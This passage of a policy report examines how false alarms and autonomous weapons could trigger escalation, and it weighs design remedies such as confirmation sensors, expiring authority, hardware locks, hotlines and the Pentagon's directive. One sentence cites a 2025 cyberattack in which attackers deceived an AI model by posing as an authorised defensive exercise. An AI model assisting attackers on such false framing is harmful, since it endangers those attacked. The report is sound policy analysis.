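American officers noticed unusual Soviet activity. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response, and his commander agreed. The advisory board praised such restraint but attributed it to instinct, not to good information. Perroots later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known then what he learned afterwards. The escalation may have stopped partly because he did not know how far the Soviet preparations had gone.

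### Wargames with autonomous forces

No real crisis has tested two large autonomous forces against each other, so researchers have used wargames. The research institute RAND published the best-known one in 2020. Lead researcher Yuna Wong explained the scenario in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominates East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all four have AI and autonomous weapons. Players could change how much autonomy their systems had. China left many battlefield decisions to machines, while Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge but sent uncrewed systems to the front.

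The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, describes the moves:

| Action | Response |
|---|---|
| The United States uses a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI adviser | It has little effect |
| Japan and the United States hold an exercise with their ships' missile defences on full autonomy | China only watches |
| China's AI sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The Americans cannot see the point, and the blockade fails |
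| China begins a submarine campaign and sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship | Japan and the United States send forces to hunt submarines |
| China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft | They sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths |
| China fires missiles at the American and Japanese fleets | The fleets suffer casualties and withdraw |

The American players said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers. Wong said of the first deaths, "It was a different game after that." RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be bad at recognising signals of de-escalation. It judged escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. Having people make the decisions and machines in the line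 of fire was safer, but it let China take the initiative.

This was one game, and its results depended on who was playing. It did not begin with a false alarm. The Americans misunderstood the purpose of the blockade, but they and the Japanese chose to sink a crewed submarine after losing only machines. Players also used the autonomy settings to show resolve, and the missile defences, the most visible example, provoked nothing. No airliner or stray drone came near the ships while the defences were on their autonomous setting, so the game did not test the main danger of that setting.

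Other games suggest that losing a machine angers leaders less than losing people does. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames, described in The Forge, players retaliated less aggressively when they lost a drone than when they lost a crewed aircraft. The Forge argues that this can encourage recklessness, because each side thinks it can safely destroy the other's drones. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a strike, called it off less than an hour beforehand, and chose cyberattacks instead.

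Later games give mixed evidence on whether AI makes escalation more likely. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 in which uncertainty about a rival's algorithms led experienced players to escalate more, but only after fighting had begun. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) set AI players against each other and were surprised when two nuclear powers at first avoided war.

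Forgiveness did badly in a Taiwan crisis game run by the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports that the team playing China attacked Taiwanese-held islands when it faced an AI-advised American side that wanted to avoid confrontation, but backed down against a firmer human one. Americans played the Chinese side, so Beijing might behave differently. Still, the game shows that an opponent may take advantage of a side that ignores its alerts, a risk the copying model leaves out.

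A tabletop game run by the policy organisation CNAS and the Hoover Institution produced a more encouraging result for one-sided restraint. Breaking Defense reports that experts in the game thought the United States should adopt safety rules for drones even if China refused or broke its promise. The two results are compatible, since an opponent can exploit rules that prevent collisions much less than it can exploit a reluctance to respond to an attack.

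### Why errors have seldom led to war

Errors have rarely spread, which is the strongest evidence against this theory. No known false alarm has started a war, and neither the Vincennes nor the PS752 shootdown led to one. The most obvious explanation is that R is usually well below 1. Many errors, such as false alarms that end within minutes and shootdowns of friendly aircraft, never reach the opponent.

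Errors that the opponent learns about are a better test, but there are few of them. Three prominent ones threatened or killed the opponent's own people or an ally's: the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet shootdown of a Korean airliner in 1983 and the Vincennes shootdown. None is known to have led to a military response, although, according to The Forge, Iran's leaders believed the Vincennes had fired deliberately. If responses occur at random, the chance of seeing none after three errors is e^(−3R), which is at least 5% for any R up to about 1. Three cases are therefore too few to rule out an R close to the danger point.

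A second explanation is that leaders step back, as Brezhnev did in 1973 and Trump did in 2019. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study how smaller wars could draw in great powers. They argue that the Cold War stayed cold because governments managed a continuously high risk. Governments could talk to each other, had hours to decide, were not fully bound to what their allies did and recognised the same nuclear red lines. In the paper's model, the chance of a great-power war is proportional to the share of crises that leaders fail to calm, so the risk doubles if the share they calm falls from 99% to 98%, although they would still seem very reliable. Automation could make leaders less able to calm crises by giving them less time to decide.

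Luck is harder to separate from skill. The Hudson Institute cites Scott Sagan's phrase "the catch 22 of close calls", which means that the same incident can show that the safeguards work or that they nearly failed. Perroots made a good decision with incomplete information, but the record cannot show how often another officer would have done the same.

Selection also distorts the evidence. If a false alarm had caused a full nuclear war, few people would be left to study it, so the absence of such a war is weaker evidence than it seems. But this would not hide chains that stopped short of one. If R had usually been about 0.9, around 59% of errors would have triggered at least one more event, and the historical record should contain many alerts answered by counter-alerts. It contains only a few, although secrecy may hide others. That small number is good evidence that R has normally been low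 in peacetime.

In war, an error that leads to retaliation may look like just another attack, and so may never appear on a list of famous false alarms. The Forge argues that mistakes by Azerbaijani drone operators in the 2020 war with Armenia led to strikes on civilian areas, and that both sides then hit each other's towns until peacekeepers arrived. It is difficult to tell which of those strikes were errors.

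R may be much higher when both sides are already on alert. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane on a flight to the North Pole lost its way and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it, so one navigation error set off two military responses within hours. Sagan recounts in *The Limits of Safety* that the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because US forces were on higher alert. The U-2 got away before the fighters met, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber.

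## Ways to design authority so that a false alarm does less harm

American commanders could have designed the alert of October 1962 to put more fighters in the air but leave the fighters' nuclear missiles in storage. The U-2's navigation error would then have been less dangerous, but the fighters would have been less able to stop Soviet bombers in an attack.

Other remedies make errors rarer when the threat level is high, reduce the harm an error causes, or make that harm less likely to alarm the opponent. Nearly all of them involve the same kind of tradeoff, because they take more time or let more real attacks through.

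### Stronger evidence before firing

A force can make errors rarer by requiring confirmation from a physically different sensor. A radar and an infrared camera seldom fail for the same reason, but one fault can cause the same error on two screens that share a computer or on two ships that run the same software. Strategic Air Command moved towards a rule of this kind after the false alarms of June 1980.

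Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack takes time and causes more misses. If two sensors each detect 90% of attackers independently and both must agree, they detect only 81%. Waiting for the second sensor can also use up the whole warning time, as in Marsh's estimates for a submarine's missile. A force can limit these problems by requiring confirmation only for actions it cannot undo. For example, people can run to a shelter after a warning from one radar and come out again if the radar was wrong.

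Another remedy prevents a crew from counting the same evidence twice. Software would record which reports had raised the threat level. When the crew assessed a contact, the software would recalculate the level without the reports about that contact. If the software stores the level as odds, it can remove a report's effect simply by dividing the odds by that report's likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, this correction would lower the estimated chance that the charter flight was hostile from 4% to the correct 0.2%.

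The software would have to leave out everything that came from the same source, not just one contact at a time. In June 1980 a single chip produced 200 false missiles, and each seemed to support the others, so leaving out one would not have helped. An attack that only one radar could see would take longer to identify, because that radar could not both raise the alarm and confirm the targets.

### Limits on what a higher level releases

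A higher threat level does less harm if it loosens the rules on only one of actions, evidence or approvals. In the earlier example, a looser standard of evidence and fewer approvals together multiplied the number of innocent aircraft fired on by about 1,600. Dropping the approvals but keeping the standard of evidence would multiply it by only ten.

Keeping a strict standard of evidence can let real attackers through. In the example, the quiet-day threshold missed most attackers, which would leave a base badly defended. With much better sensors, the same threshold caught most of them, so keeping it would weaken the defense far less. The case for widening one permission at a time therefore depends heavily on how good the sensors are.

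Some actions can stay forbidden at every threat level. The US Army already forbids crews to fire at an aircraft they have identified as friendly, whatever the weapons control status. Commanders could also forbid a battery to fire across a border, or limit the number of missiles it can launch before a person resets it. A launch limit would not save the first misclassified aircraft, but it could save later ones. A ban on firing across a border could keep the error from becoming an attack on another country. However, an enemy who learned of the ban could put launchers just beyond the border, and a launch limit could stop a battery from firing in the middle of a saturation attack.

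### Time limits and delays

Designers can make wider authority expire unless someone renews it, which limits how long a false alarm can endanger aircraft. The Department of Defense already applies this idea to single engagements. If an autonomous weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from its operator. A similar rule for posture would return a battery to weapons tight after a set time unless an officer cited new evidence of an attack.

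Authority that expires unless renewed would reverse the US Army's practice, in which a battery that has lost contact keeps its last weapons control status indefinitely. The Army's practice allows for an attack that destroys the headquarters, which could then no longer renew the battery's authority. Letting the battery's own commander renew it would solve that problem, but renewal would become a habit unless it required new evidence.

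The threat level could also rise slowly and fall quickly, whereas the Army's rules make it easier to raise than to lower. If a false alarm raises the level after every 100 hours of normal alert, on average, and lowering it takes ten hours, the force spends about 9% of its time at an unjustified level. Lowering it in one hour would reduce that share to about 1%.

Delaying the rise in authority would filter out alarms that people can disprove quickly. NORAD's conference rejected the alarm of November 1979 within six minutes, so a ten-minute delay would have outlasted it. But many real attacks would also be over in ten minutes. It makes more sense to stagger the response, so that people take shelter and radars start up at once, while authority to fire widens later. Returning to normal quickly is also risky, because an enemy could pause after one salvo and fire again once the defenders had relaxed.

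For weapons that fire unless a person vetoes them, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a minimum of five seconds to intervene. If six missiles arrive together and the five-second periods run at the same time, the rule delays the response by only five seconds, but one operator can't judge six objects in that time, so such a short delay may give little protection against a false alarm. If the periods run one after another, the last launch waits 30 seconds.

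What a system does when a delay runs out matters as much as how long the delay lasts. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes that an autonomous system should pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if it has not received authorization. Under a human veto, the weapon fires if nobody objects. Oktenli would let a system act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible, such as moving or collecting more sensor data, but would require a person's approval for a strike that risked irreversible harm.

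This ties authority to the consequences of an action, not to the threat level, so a false alarm would not widen it. It works less well for missile defence, because a shot that seems harmless, at an incoming missile, may actually hit a Tornado jet with two people aboard. If every such shot needed approval, a defence that has to react within milliseconds would be useless, and a slower one might be unable to fire if its radio were jammed.

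### Equipment that enforces the limits

The launcher that shot down Flight PS752 let its operator fire without the order that Iran's rules required. Software or a physical lock could have enforced the rule. Oktenli wants such a check to be separate from the AI system it governs, preferably anchored in hardware the AI cannot control. An enemy who deceived the AI with false inputs would still have to defeat the check. As an example, Oktenli cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers deceived an AI model by presenting their work as part of an authorised defensive exercise.

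The check should also examine sequences of actions, because an autonomous system can take hundreds of small steps a minute that are each harmless but together amount to an attack. For example, moving towards a border, switching on a targeting radar and opening a missile door might each be permissible, but an opponent who saw all three could reasonably fear an attack.

Oktenli reports no tests of such a system. If the lock relies on the same classification as the weapon, it will permit a shot at a misclassified airliner. A failed link can stop a crew from defending itself if the lock relies on a distant headquarters. A lock would therefore be most useful for rules that a machine can check locally and reliably, such as a time limit or a ban on firing in a certain direction.

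### One battery with two permission tables

Suppose a battery defends an air base near a border. At the yellow threat level, it is under weapons tight and needs its headquarters' approval for every shot. Its commanders are choosing between two permission tables for the red level.

| At red | Broad table | Narrow table |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Fire at anything that does not give a friendly IFF reply | Fire only if the radar and an infrared camera both indicate an attacker |
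| Approval | The crew decides alone | The crew decides alone |
| Other actions | The crew may fire rockets at launch sites across the border | The crew may not fire across the border |
| Duration | Until a superior lowers the level | Ten minutes, unless an officer cites new evidence |

First, a fault in a distant radar produces six false cruise missile tracks, and software raises the threat level to red. The battery's own radar shows only a charter flight with a broken transponder, descending towards the base with 150 people aboard.

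Under the broad table, the crew fires at the charter flight and has time to fire again if the first missile misses. It also fires rockets at the supposed launch site, so the neighbouring country has a real attack to respond to. The level stays at red, so the next aircraft with a faulty transponder faces the same danger. Under the narrow table, the camera shows within 15 seconds that the aircraft is an airliner, and the crew does not fire. Nobody can cite new evidence, so the battery returns to yellow after ten minutes.

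If six real cruise missiles now approach, the crew has 80 seconds to launch and six interceptors that each hit 80% of the time. Under the broad table, the crew launches one every five seconds and engages all six missiles. On average, 1.2 get through. Under the narrow table, the camera takes 15 seconds to examine each missile, so the crew can confirm and engage only five. On average, the crew destroys four and two get through. The launch sites also survive until the government approves a strike, so the enemy may have time to fire again.

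If each missile that gets through kills ten people, the narrow table results in eight more deaths than the broad table in a real attack, ignoring any second salvo. The broad table results in 150 deaths in the false alarm, ignoring any retaliation. On those figures, the broad table is better only if real attacks are more than about 19 times as common as false alarms of this kind. If each missile that gets through hits a crowded barracks and kills 100 people, the broad table is better once real attacks are about twice as common as these false alarms.

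A small change would remove most of the narrow table's disadvantage. Once the camera has confirmed one missile, the table could allow the crew one minute to fire at any other object with nearly the same speed, height and course. The crew would then engage all six missiles within 45 seconds, and an average of 1.2 would get through, as under the broad table. The charter flight would still be safe, because it is much slower than a cruise missile.

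Bad weather is harder to deal with. In thick cloud the camera couldn't detect the missiles, and all six could arrive without the crew having authority to fire. The base would need either a second radar at another site or a rule that let the crew rely on weaker evidence, which would put the charter flight at risk again. Commanders would have to choose before the crisis, and an enemy who knew their choice could wait for cloud.

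### The objection that tighter rules invite attack

An enemy who knows that a crew must wait will try to strike while it waits. The attack on the Stark showed the harm that a missed threat can do, and the Chinese team in the National Security Institute's Taiwan game exploited its opponent's caution. Even Oktenli, who wants strict limits, argues that slowing autonomous systems to human speed would give an advantage to any enemy that did not do the same.

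The objection is strongest where one hit could destroy the defender and the crew has only seconds of warning, as on a warship close to an enemy coast. There may be no time to check a second sensor. It can be better to leave the crew's authority wide and keep innocent traffic away, for example by closing the airspace, because this does not slow the crew.

In other cases, this objection is weaker. An enemy can exploit a delay only if it knows the rule and can act before the delay ends, and governments usually keep detailed rules of engagement secret. A force can also reduce the harm from a miss by using shelters, decoys and dispersed aircraft. In the example above, shelters that halved the deaths from each missile would also halve the extra deaths under the narrow table.

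Loose rules can also weaken a defence. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 led to restrictions that left troops more exposed than a well-designed limit might have. Oktenli argues similarly that a commander who cannot control what a new autonomous weapon may attack will hesitate to use it at all. This is plausible, but commanders under pressure have sometimes accepted systems they did not understand, including Patriot's automatic mode.

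Wide authority can also frighten an opponent into attacking first, as in Schelling's model. A commander cannot use that model or the wargames to work out how large this effect is compared with the benefit of a faster defence. The effect probably matters most between nuclear powers, where each side watches the other's alerts closely.

### Stock markets: less authority under stress

Stock exchanges use the opposite design, in which traders can do less when prices move violently. After the crash of October 1987, American regulators introduced automatic trading halts. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The halts give people time to check whether the fall reflects real news or only other traders' selling.

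Even a very short pause can break a chain of automated reactions. On 6 May 2010, computer trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main share-index future for five seconds, and the future's price then began to recover. Other market conditions were also changing, so the pause may not fully explain the recovery.

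In January 2016, new rules in China stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and regulators suspended the rules that night. A common explanation is that traders rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. A commander who expected to lose the authority to fire once the threat level rose would have a similar reason to fire early.

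Armed forces can only partly copy trading halts. An exchange stops every trader, but a commander can stop only one side, so a halt helps the attacker if the attack is real. Exchanges can also cancel mistaken trades, as they did with thousands after the 2010 crash, but a commander cannot undo a missile strike on an airliner.

A military halt would work better if it responded to signs that the force's own equipment was unreliable. On the Gettysburg, repeated IFF failures and the loss of Link 16 could have triggered tighter rules for firing at unidentified aircraft. But an enemy could cause such signs by jamming the ship, so a complete halt would be dangerous. The crew could instead use data from other sensors and require a second officer's agreement, while keeping the right to shoot at confirmed attackers.

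### Hotlines and accident messages

A side that makes an error can tell its opponent what happened, so that the opponent is less likely to raise its own alert level. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, after slow communications hampered them during the Cuban missile crisis. In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, each promised to notify the other at once of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems if these could create such a risk.

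In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a system of urgent messages called NUCFLASH. Preparing the messages in advance saves time and avoids the danger that a hurried translation will sound like a threat. The National Security Archive first published the agreement in *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. American forces also use the word "NUCFLASH" in their own reports of incidents that could create a risk of nuclear war.

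Later agreements tried to prevent false alarms as well as explain them. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange official notices around the clock, and in 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. A notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the screens, and Norway's notice of a 1995 rocket launch did not reach them.

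These arrangements rarely cause a defender to miss an attack, but they have other drawbacks. A government that admits an error reveals a weakness in its warning system, and an attacker could send a false reassurance. The arrangements also work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Automated forces that respond to each other within seconds could also escalate before anyone had written the first message.

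### Rules at the end of 2026

The main American rule is still the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline has passed, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. The January 2023 text remains the best public guide.

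According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the original DOD directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human "in the loop". The 2023 version kept this approach and requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the setting.

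The Department of Defense does not mention threat levels in the directive, but several provisions affect authority that changes with posture:

- Commanders may not use a weapon with more autonomy than its approval allows. A crisis therefore does not by itself entitle them to switch a semi-autonomous weapon to full automation.
- In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. This safeguard can itself weaken as danger rises.
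- Testers must identify any new "operating state" that a software change creates, and must test it when the Pentagon's chief weapons tester directs. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require them to test the whole system again.
- Screens and controls must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Controls that met this standard might have prevented the accidental Patriot launch of 2 April 2003.

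The directive exempts supervised defences against saturation attacks from senior review. This is understandable, since these defences have little time to respond, have a narrow task, and still need ordinary approval and testing. But the exemption depends on what a weapon is meant to attack, and the weapon can still target a piloted aircraft that the computer labels as a missile. Senior officials therefore give less scrutiny to the weapons most likely to gain authority in an attack.

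The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that calculates a threat level or writes an intelligence report can fall outside it, even when its output leads a commander to loosen the rules for every weapon in the area.

The written rules may not always be followed in practice. An October report by a congressional watchdog found that military AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. It wants a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

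Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The draft would require ways to stop a weapon and return it to manual control, along with records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses, which would help show whether errors become more common at higher threat levels. However, the administration has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee testing.

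#### Nuclear weapons

American law does not firmly guarantee human control over nuclear use. The defence act for 2025 says AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but this is a statement of policy and not a ban. A 2024 framework issued under President Biden had gone further by forbidding agencies to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to nuclear decisions. The White House rescinded the memorandum behind that framework and its associated guidance in June 2026, so the prohibition has probably lapsed.

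The Senate committee's draft would forbid using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would apply at every threat level, which is the right kind of limit when nobody could reverse an error. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. It contains no exception for a crisis, but it has no means of verification and does not cover the software that warns leaders of an attack. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and communications. The resolution called for human control, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Neither the statement nor the resolution specifies how much evidence leaders should require as the threat level rises.

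#### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. It had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026, but Just Security reported in July that even the definition of the weapons was still disputed.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UN expert group has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Of the international proposals, this wording comes closest to addressing authority that changes with posture, because a crisis is clearly part of the context. But it leaves open whether human control should increase or decrease in a crisis. One government could argue for less human control during an attack because there is so little time, and another for more because targets are harder to identify.
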